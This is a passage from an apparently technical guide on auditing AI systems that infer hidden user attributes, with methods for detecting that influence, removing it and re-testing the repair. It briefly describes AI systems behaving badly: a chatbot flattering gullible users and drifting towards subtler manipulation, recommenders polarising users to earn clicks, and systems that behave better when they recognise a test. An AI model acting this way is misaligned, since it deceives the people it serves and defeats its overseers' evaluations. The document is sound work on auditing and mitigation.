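An auditor who pasted all the evidence into one test message would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores it. Such a test can also miss an agent that gathers information. If the agent asks a question after the first cue and turns pushy only after a revealing answer, the test needs a simulated user who replies. The auditor should therefore let the agent act between cues, and vary the cues' spacing and order.

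### Step three: read the memory, then alter it

The auditor can also use matched runs to study the agent's memory. The auditor saves the memory at the same turn of both runs in each pair and trains a probe to predict from it which user was gullible, with the same controls as for any other probe. To test whether the agent uses this information, the auditor can, for example, replace its memory at turn 10 of the ordinary user's conversation with the memory from the gullible user's conversation, keeping the user's next message the same. If the agent's answer changes, the memory caused the change.

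A transplant replaces everything in memory, so it shows only that something there matters. Changing the memory only along the probe's direction tests the variable more directly.

An edit to memory may fade quickly. Li and colleagues ran trained recurrent agents in pairs, slightly disturbed one of each pair, and found that the two converged, whereas untrained networks diverged. If a difference shrinks by 10% at each step, only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. The auditor should therefore look at the first few actions after an edit, or renew the edit at every step, before deciding that it had no effect.

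In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy to control a robot hand in simulations that varied the cube's size, friction and other physical properties, without giving it their values. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each, and in some experiments erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips. The hand slowed down after each erasure and then sped up again as the memory refilled, so the policy was using its memory. Probes could also read physical properties from the memory. In OpenAI's earlier work on a hand that turned a block, a probe could correctly predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases after five seconds of handling. But erasing the memory removes every estimate at once, so these experiments don't show that the size estimate itself helped.

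In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar buildings without images, sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time. Their performance kept improving until their memory covered roughly the last 1,000 steps, so they used information from long before. The researchers could also decode a map of the building from the memory, and a second agent that started with this memory found shorter routes, so the map is represented in a form that an agent can use. However, no one altered the map inside the original agent to see whether its route changed, so the evidence doesn't show that the original agent used the map to navigate.

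*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that an agent uses information it represents. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's memory to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the memory along the probes' directions so that it represented the long route. The agent often followed the edited plan, which shows that it used the plan and did not merely represent it. The plan concerned the agent's own future moves, but an auditor could use the same method to test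 whether a policy uses an estimate of a hidden fact about the world, such as a user's gullibility.

### Step four: test for influence on the environment

A policy can also earn reward by changing a hidden variable instead of responding to it. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It is possible if a diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what users click on. The system may earn more reward by making users' opinions more extreme if that makes their clicks easier to predict.

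Developers sometimes try to prevent this by training the system to maximize only its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, devised small "unit tests" of whether that works. The agent in effect plays a prisoner's dilemma with its future self. Suppose defecting earns 1 immediately, while cooperating earns nothing immediately but adds 2 to the reward at the next step. Always cooperating then earns 2 per step, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should still always defect, so cooperation is a sign that training has taught it to give up immediate reward to improve its future environment.

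One training method that failed was population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each agent learned only from immediate rewards, but the copying favoured agents with high rewards over a longer period, and those were the cooperators. Q-learning also failed sometimes. Stretches of cooperation earn more than stretches of defection, so an agent that doesn't observe its own previous action can wrongly credit the higher reward to its current choice.

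Both methods passed when the researchers kept moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's actions changed conditions for another agent. The test therefore isolates the cause well. In a simple simulation of content recommendation, the researchers found that strong versions of population-based training improved performance partly by changing the users.

A failed unit test shows that a training method can reward influence on the environment, even when the stated objective does not. Passing is weaker evidence, because a game with two actions has only one way to gain influence. An auditor who can retrain the recommender should also train one copy with simulated users whose opinions can change and another with users whose opinions cannot. If only the first copy learns to favour polarising posts, the chance to change opinions is the likely reason.

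### Constructed accounts and paired adverts

Outsiders rarely get a simulator of a live system, but they can create accounts that differ only in the variable of interest. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Tschantz and Anupam Datta used software to simulate web users, set each user's gender at random on Google's settings page, send them all to the same job sites and record the adverts that followed. One advert offered coaching for jobs paying over $200,000 a year. Google showed it 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

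Random assignment makes gender the likely cause of that gap, but the researchers could not tell whether the advertiser's choices, Google's algorithm or competition from other advertisers produced it. They also could not assume that the accounts were independent, since accounts that browse at the same time may compete for the same adverts. They therefore used a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the reshuffled groups differ by at least as much. If a system has memory, the auditor also has to build up each account's history in order, over days or weeks.

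Constructed accounts don't react as real people do. An auditor can avoid this problem by showing paired adverts to real people and varying the advert or its settings. Lambrecht and Tucker's single careers advert revealed a gap but not its cause. Two adverts that differ in one respect give better evidence of the cause.

The auditor still needs to know who received each advert. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency's Google adverts for small-business support and found that Google delivered them disproportionately to users it had labelled male. But Google has no gender label for some users. These users are more likely to be non-binary. They are also more likely to be poor, because poor people tend to be less active online and so are harder to label. An audit that leaves these users out may miss the people the agency most needs to reach.

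### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest public test of these methods concerns a system that uses reinforcement learning to reduce discrimination. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to choose who received housing adverts. The settlement, summarised on the U.S. Department of Justice's web page about the case, required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta later volunteered to extend it to employment and credit adverts, as Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*.

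VRS compares the people who could have received an advert with those who did. If women should make up 50% of an advert's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) but make up 60%, the "variance" is 10%, because moving 10% of impressions from women to men would close the gap. Under the settlement's targets, 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by gender, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race.

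Meta's engineers describe the mechanism in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Whenever a housing advert might appear, a controller decides whether to raise its bid in the auction. The controller's inputs are the groups the advert has under-served so far and a numerical summary of the user that Meta builds without using gender or race. Its reward arrives only after a batch of impressions. When women are under-served, the reward is the number of impressions that went to women minus the number that went to men, with noise added for privacy. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race with BISG.

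The controller never receives an individual user's gender, but this reward trains it to infer gender. When women are under-served, raising the bid increases the reward on average only for users who are more likely than not to be women, just as flattery increased the imaginary chatbot's reward only with users who were probably gullible. Here, most people would approve of the inference's purpose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if VRS works, the effect is the same as if it used the protected attributes directly.

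The settlement's official reviewer, a consultancy called Guidehouse, recalculated the variances from aggregate figures that Meta supplied, and ran no adverts of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent experiment, described in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran the same advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which switches VRS on, and once without the declaration. None of the adverts was actually for housing, since Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing advert. They built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and gender, and spent $20 on each advert over 24 hours. They tested six adverts for two attributes, with three repetitions, for a total of 36 pairs.

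VRS clearly changed who received the adverts. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, VRS brought it below 5%. The variance by gender had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers did not know Meta's target for each group and estimated it by averaging the results of the adverts that ran with VRS. Those adverts tend to be close to their own average, so the experiment is stronger evidence that VRS made delivery more consistent than that it hit the right target. The researchers also had to run the two adverts in each pair on separate audiences to stop them competing with each other, so other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other.

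VRS brought this improvement, but adverts using it reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product advert, both groups received less exposure than before. When the researchers instead split the budget equally among separate campaigns for each group, they usually reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money.

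The voluntary extension of VRS to employment and credit adverts seemed to have much less effect. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair-product advert's audience without VRS, 43–44% when it was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit. This comparison used one advert and three repetitions, so more adverts would need to be tested to show how VRS treats job adverts in general.

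Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The targets count impressions instead of individuals, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give the same weight to small and large adverts. In a sample of political adverts, exempting the largest 19% would have exempted 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers did not show that Meta took advantage of either gap.

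Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no extension. In their June 2026 paper, Corpus and Koenecke still described VRS as operating. The scheduled oversight period is now over, so past compliance reports are weak evidence of how VRS behaves today. Running new paired adverts would be the most direct way to find out.

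### When the test differs from real use

Meta's results show that a simulator can overestimate how well a system will work in practice. In simulation, the best version of VRS reduced the share of adverts with a variance above 10% by 92% for gender and 68% for race. In a two-week test on the live system, the reductions were 76% and 54%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions.

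A simulator can hide an influence completely if it lacks the real correlations between the hidden variable and what the policy observes. Suppose gullible customers tend to write late at night, and a chatbot has learned to be pushy then. If the simulator assigns times at random, gullible and ordinary users will get the same treatment on average, and the matched runs will show no effect. The auditor can check for this by training one classifier to predict the hidden variable from simulated conversations and another to predict it from real, labelled ones. If the AUC is 0.60 on simulated conversations and 0.80 on real ones, the simulator has left out cues that the policy could use.

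A capable system may also recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. The auditor should therefore build test conversations from real ones where possible, and compare the policy's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use.

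## Removing an influence and checking that it is gone

After an auditor shows that a system uses a hidden variable, someone still has to decide whether to stop that use, because the tests give the same kind of result for harmful and valuable uses. Datta and colleagues leave this decision to a human judge and repair a program only if the judge objects.

### Deciding whether the use is acceptable

Suppose the hospital in the severity example can treat only 100 of its 200 patients. Treating the severe ones saves 20 lives, and choosing at random saves 12.5. If a model can infer severity from other records, removing that inference would result in seven or eight more deaths. The insurer's implicit estimate of ethnicity adds 120 to the price in the north. Removing it would leave the average price at 500, so the insurer would lose nothing overall unless customers switched to a competitor.

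Severity is also the reason for treating someone. Ethnicity, by contrast, stands in for whatever raises claims in one group, and the insurer could try to measure that directly. Datta and colleagues make a similar distinction for credit. They say a lender's use of health information may be inappropriate, but they would consider an exception for proxies that bear directly on creditworthiness, such as income and expenses.

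Many cases are less clear. A severity estimate can be worse for one group than another, as happened when a developer used medical spending as a proxy for need. The same estimate could be acceptable when used on a hospital ward but not when used by a life insurer. Whoever decides whether an influence is acceptable should write down the reasons before choosing a remedy, because those reasons determine what the remedy must preserve. If theft is an acceptable reason to charge northerners more, a remedy that also removes the effect of theft removes too much.

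### Dropping or altering the proxy

The easiest remedy is to delete the proxy and retrain, which requires no group labels. In the postcode example, members of B pay 72 more than members of A on average. Suppose the insurer drops the postcode but still records who rents, and three quarters of northerners rent compared with a quarter of southerners. Renting has no effect on claims, but the retrained model charges renters 530 and everyone else 470 because renters tend to live in the north. The gap between the groups shrinks to 18 but does not disappear. Each additional input correlated with the postcode would restore more of the gap.

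Deletion also discards legitimate signal. If theft adds 30 to every northern claim, an insurer without the postcode can no longer charge for it.

Datta and colleagues propose a narrower repair for programs whose code the auditor can read. Their algorithm starts from the expression the judge rejected and tries replacements for nearby expressions. Among the replacements that bring either the association or the influence below the chosen threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least. They prove that this removes the rejected instance of proxy use, but only as the thresholds define it.

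Sharma instead keeps the proxy and changes its values. A "feature adjuster" calculates a correction for each person from the other inputs and adds it to the proxy:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x_{\text{proxy}} + g(x_{\text{others}})$$

Training chooses g to lower the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature, while penalizing large corrections. Training requires group labels, but the finished adjuster does not.

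In tests on artificial data, every proxy feature passed Sharma's test after adjustment. When the proxy strongly predicted the outcome, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also adjusted education level, which had barely qualified as a proxy for a small racial category in Californian census data. One adjuster cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the feature's contribution to predicting income. Adding random noise cut the share only to 20% and eliminated that contribution.

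However, the model can undo the adjustment. Suppose the proxy is length of credit history, which reveals age, and the adjuster subtracts 10 years for homeowners. An adjusted value of 5 could then mean a renter with 5 years of history or a homeowner with 15, so by itself it reveals less about age. But the lending model also receives home ownership, so it can add the 10 years back. The same holds for any g, because the model receives all the inputs used to calculate g. Together, the inputs reveal exactly as much about the group as before.

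This may partly explain why the adjusted feature predicts so well, since a model can't subtract random noise in the same way. A lender could adjust every flagged feature, pass Sharma's test on each, and still leave the influence on its decisions intact.

### Averaging over a fixed mix

The discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues changes how the model uses its inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the formula as

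$$h^*(x) = \sum_d E[Y \mid x, d]\,P^*(d)$$

The insurer first fits a model that includes the protected attribute, then averages its predictions over a fixed mix of groups, P*. Because the mix is the same for every customer, the price no longer depends on how much x reveals about d. In the postcode example with equal groups, the price is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500 in both areas. If theft adds 30 in the north, the rules compare as follows.

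| Pricing rule | North | South | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode alone | 590 | 440 | Not needed |
| Postcode deleted, no other inputs | 515 | 515 | Not needed |
| Discrimination-free price | 530 | 500 | Needed to fit the model |

Only the discrimination-free price keeps the 30 and removes the 120. Members of B still pay 18 more on average, because more of them live where theft is common. The insurer loses 60 on each northern policy and gains 60 on each southern one, so a competitor that prices on postcode alone could take its southern customers.

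The mix usually matches the whole population, but *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that other choices can be justified, for example to make total premiums match total claims. Suppose there is no theft, but members of B in the north cost 700 instead of 600. An equal mix gives prices of 550 and 500, which average 525, while claims average 540. A mix with 56% B raises the average price to 540. The method also needs enough members of each group at each value of x, and it can't correct a distorted target such as medical spending.

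To stop using ethnicity with this method, the insurer also has to know its customers' ethnicity, at least for the records on which it fits the model. In work first posted in 2025, Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party hold the ethnicity labels, with random errors added for privacy. The insurer sends this party its customers' other characteristics and their claims, and receives the fitted model and the prices.

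Label errors can leave most of the price gap in place. Suppose the privacy mechanism flips each label with probability 20% and the third party treats the flipped labels as true. The prices would then be 544 in the north and 456 in the south, a gap of 88 compared with the original 120.

If the third party knows the error rate, it can undo the damage without finding out anyone's true group. Of 100 northerners, 68 are labelled B, with total claims of 40,000, and 32 are labelled A, with total claims of 16,000. Write T for the total claims of each true group:

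$$0.8\,T_B + 0.2\,T_A = 40{,}000, \qquad 0.2\,T_B + 0.8\,T_A = 16{,}000$$

The solution is 48,000 for B and 8,000 for A. Applying the same calculation to the head counts gives 80 members of B and 20 of A, so the averages are 600 and 400, which are correct. If the error rate were wrongly assumed to be 10%, the prices would be 533 and 467. Zhang and colleagues develop estimators for both known and unknown error rates.

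In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) start from a model of losses that includes the protected attribute. They look for the smallest change to the model's probabilities that makes the price insensitive to small shifts in that attribute. They also require expected claims at each x to stay the same, to avoid subsidies between customers.

If an insurer charges expected claims, this second requirement fixes the price at E[Y | x], so northerners still pay 560 and southerners 440. The method can change only prices that also reflect risk, such as those based on the worst few per cent of outcomes. Miao and Pesenti make the requirement optional and leave indirect discrimination to future work. The fixed mix is still the better remedy for the postcode problem.

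### Erasing the variable inside a network

When a neural network represents the variable, a developer can try to erase it from the activations. The method in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that gives every group the same average activations:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here h̄ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The paper proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the groups' averages are equal.

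The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose an activation is always 0 for members of A, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for members of B. Both groups average 0, so the method changes nothing, but a nonlinear predictor can still identify the group by checking whether the activation is 0. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block all nonlinear predictors without damaging other information.

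Erasing a concept can also make a model's predictions much worse if the model needs that concept. In one experiment, researchers erased information about parts of speech from every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so an auditor who used it would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

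The paper's test on job prediction shows how an influence can return after it is removed. A classifier predicted people's professions from an early language model's representations of their biographies, and recognised some professions better in men and others better in women. Erasing gender from the representations cut the typical gap in recognition rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy slightly, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

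Refitting could restore the gap because equal averages across everyone don't imply equal averages within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the attribute is associated with the task, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave linear information about the attribute among people with the same outcome.

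One medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube would make the averages equal. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube would then score 0.23 and the others 1, so the tube could easily be detected from the adjusted score.

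After the researchers applied LEACE to real image models, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. But an attacker who had only the edited data detected tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a hospital that made this comparison would have judged the data safe to share.

He and colleagues therefore equalise the averages separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage within diagnoses. The method requires both labels for the same patients and, by design, leaves in any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. It therefore suits a case where the judge has accepted the diagnosis as a reason for the decision.

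An edit can be useful even if it isn't guaranteed to remove an influence completely. Karvonen and Marks's edit shrank the hiring gaps they measured, which matters more to applicants than whether a probe can still recover race.

### Repairing a policy

A repair to a policy has to hold over whole trajectories. Lear and Zhang add a penalty to the training objective of a simulated lender:

$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \beta\,C^2$$

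C is the gap between the groups in how much people's qualifications improve over a whole run, and β sets how much the gap matters. A further term keeps training stable. In three simulated loan markets, this method produced smaller gaps than the existing methods it was compared with, and its profits were fairly competitive. Adding a rule that people who would benefit equally from a loan should have similar chances of getting one tended to reduce profits.

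The amount of reward lost to such constraints varies. Valdrighi and colleagues limited the gap at every step of three simulations. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money. The figures compare their method with training for reward alone.

| Simulation | Gap, reward alone | Gap, constrained | Final score, reward alone | Final score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38 | 0.03 | 1,625 | 1,246 |
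| Bail | 0.09 | 0.05 | 999 | 991 |
| School admission | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1,220 | 1,132 |

In lending, the constraint nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about 60%. In school admission, the reduction was 40%, and the constraint achieved little because the students' starting positions mattered more than the agent's decisions. Both teams' methods also allow the policy to use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid.

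In the lending results, three existing fairness methods passed their own metric because they measured the gap in approval rates only among accepted applicants, where it is always zero. The true gaps were 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, about the same as with no fairness method.

Changing the reward can remove the reason to infer a variable in the first place. In the chatbot example, flattery earns +1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else. If an independent rater scored flattery at −1 for every user, gullibility would no longer affect the best answer. A smaller correction may only narrow the target. With a penalty of c for each flattering answer, flattery pays when the probability p that the user is gullible satisfies

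$$2p - 1 - c > 0$$

With a penalty of c = 0.5, the chatbot still flatters users who have given two cues, who are gullible with 89% probability. At c = 0.8 it stops flattering them, but it still flatters anyone who gives a third cue, which raises the probability to 99%. The flattery becomes rarer and harder to find, and the users who still receive it are those most likely to be gullible. Only a penalty of at least 1 removes the incentive. A new source of feedback can also miss some behaviour. For example, the veto model of Williams, Carroll and colleagues pushed a chatbot towards subtler manipulation.

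Limiting memory prevents an agent from combining evidence over time. If the chatbot forgot each message before reading the next, and no message contained two cues, it would never flatter anyone. But it would forget what the customer had asked for. An occasional reset only delays the inference, because an agent can refill its memory, as OpenAI's robot hand did. A memory limit also doesn't help when a single message reveals enough, as the user backgrounds did in the therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues.

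### Testing the repair

The test that guided a repair is a poor judge of it, because the repair was designed to pass. A re-test needs four things:

1. **Fresh data.** On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scores an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result says nothing about new cases. He and colleagues fit the eraser on some patients, train the attacker on others and score the attacker on a third set.
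2. **A stronger predictor.** If the repair blocked linear predictors, the auditor should try a nonlinear one. If it treated features one at a time, the new predictor should receive them all. The auditor should also check how well it detects the variable among people with the same outcome.
3. **The original decision test.** If swapping names, comparing claims regressions or running matched conversations revealed the influence, the auditor should repeat that test on new cases. For a policy, the runs should be long enough for delayed effects to appear. The auditor should also check accuracy and acceptance rates.
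4. **A repeat after each retraining.** The refitted job classifier regained most of its gender gap even though the erasure was still in place. New data, a new reward or a new model version can have the same effect.

Passing the decision test should require evidence that the effect is small. Suppose that before the repair, swapping names on 1,000 CVs changed 60 decisions in one direction and 30 in the other, a net effect of 3 percentage points. After the repair, it changes 24 and 16, a net effect of 0.8 points. McNemar's statistic is 1.6, which is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the net effect runs from −0.2 to 1.8 points. If the auditor tolerates at most 1 point in either direction, the result is inconclusive. With 4,000 CVs and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.3 points, showing that the repair had reduced the influence but not removed it.
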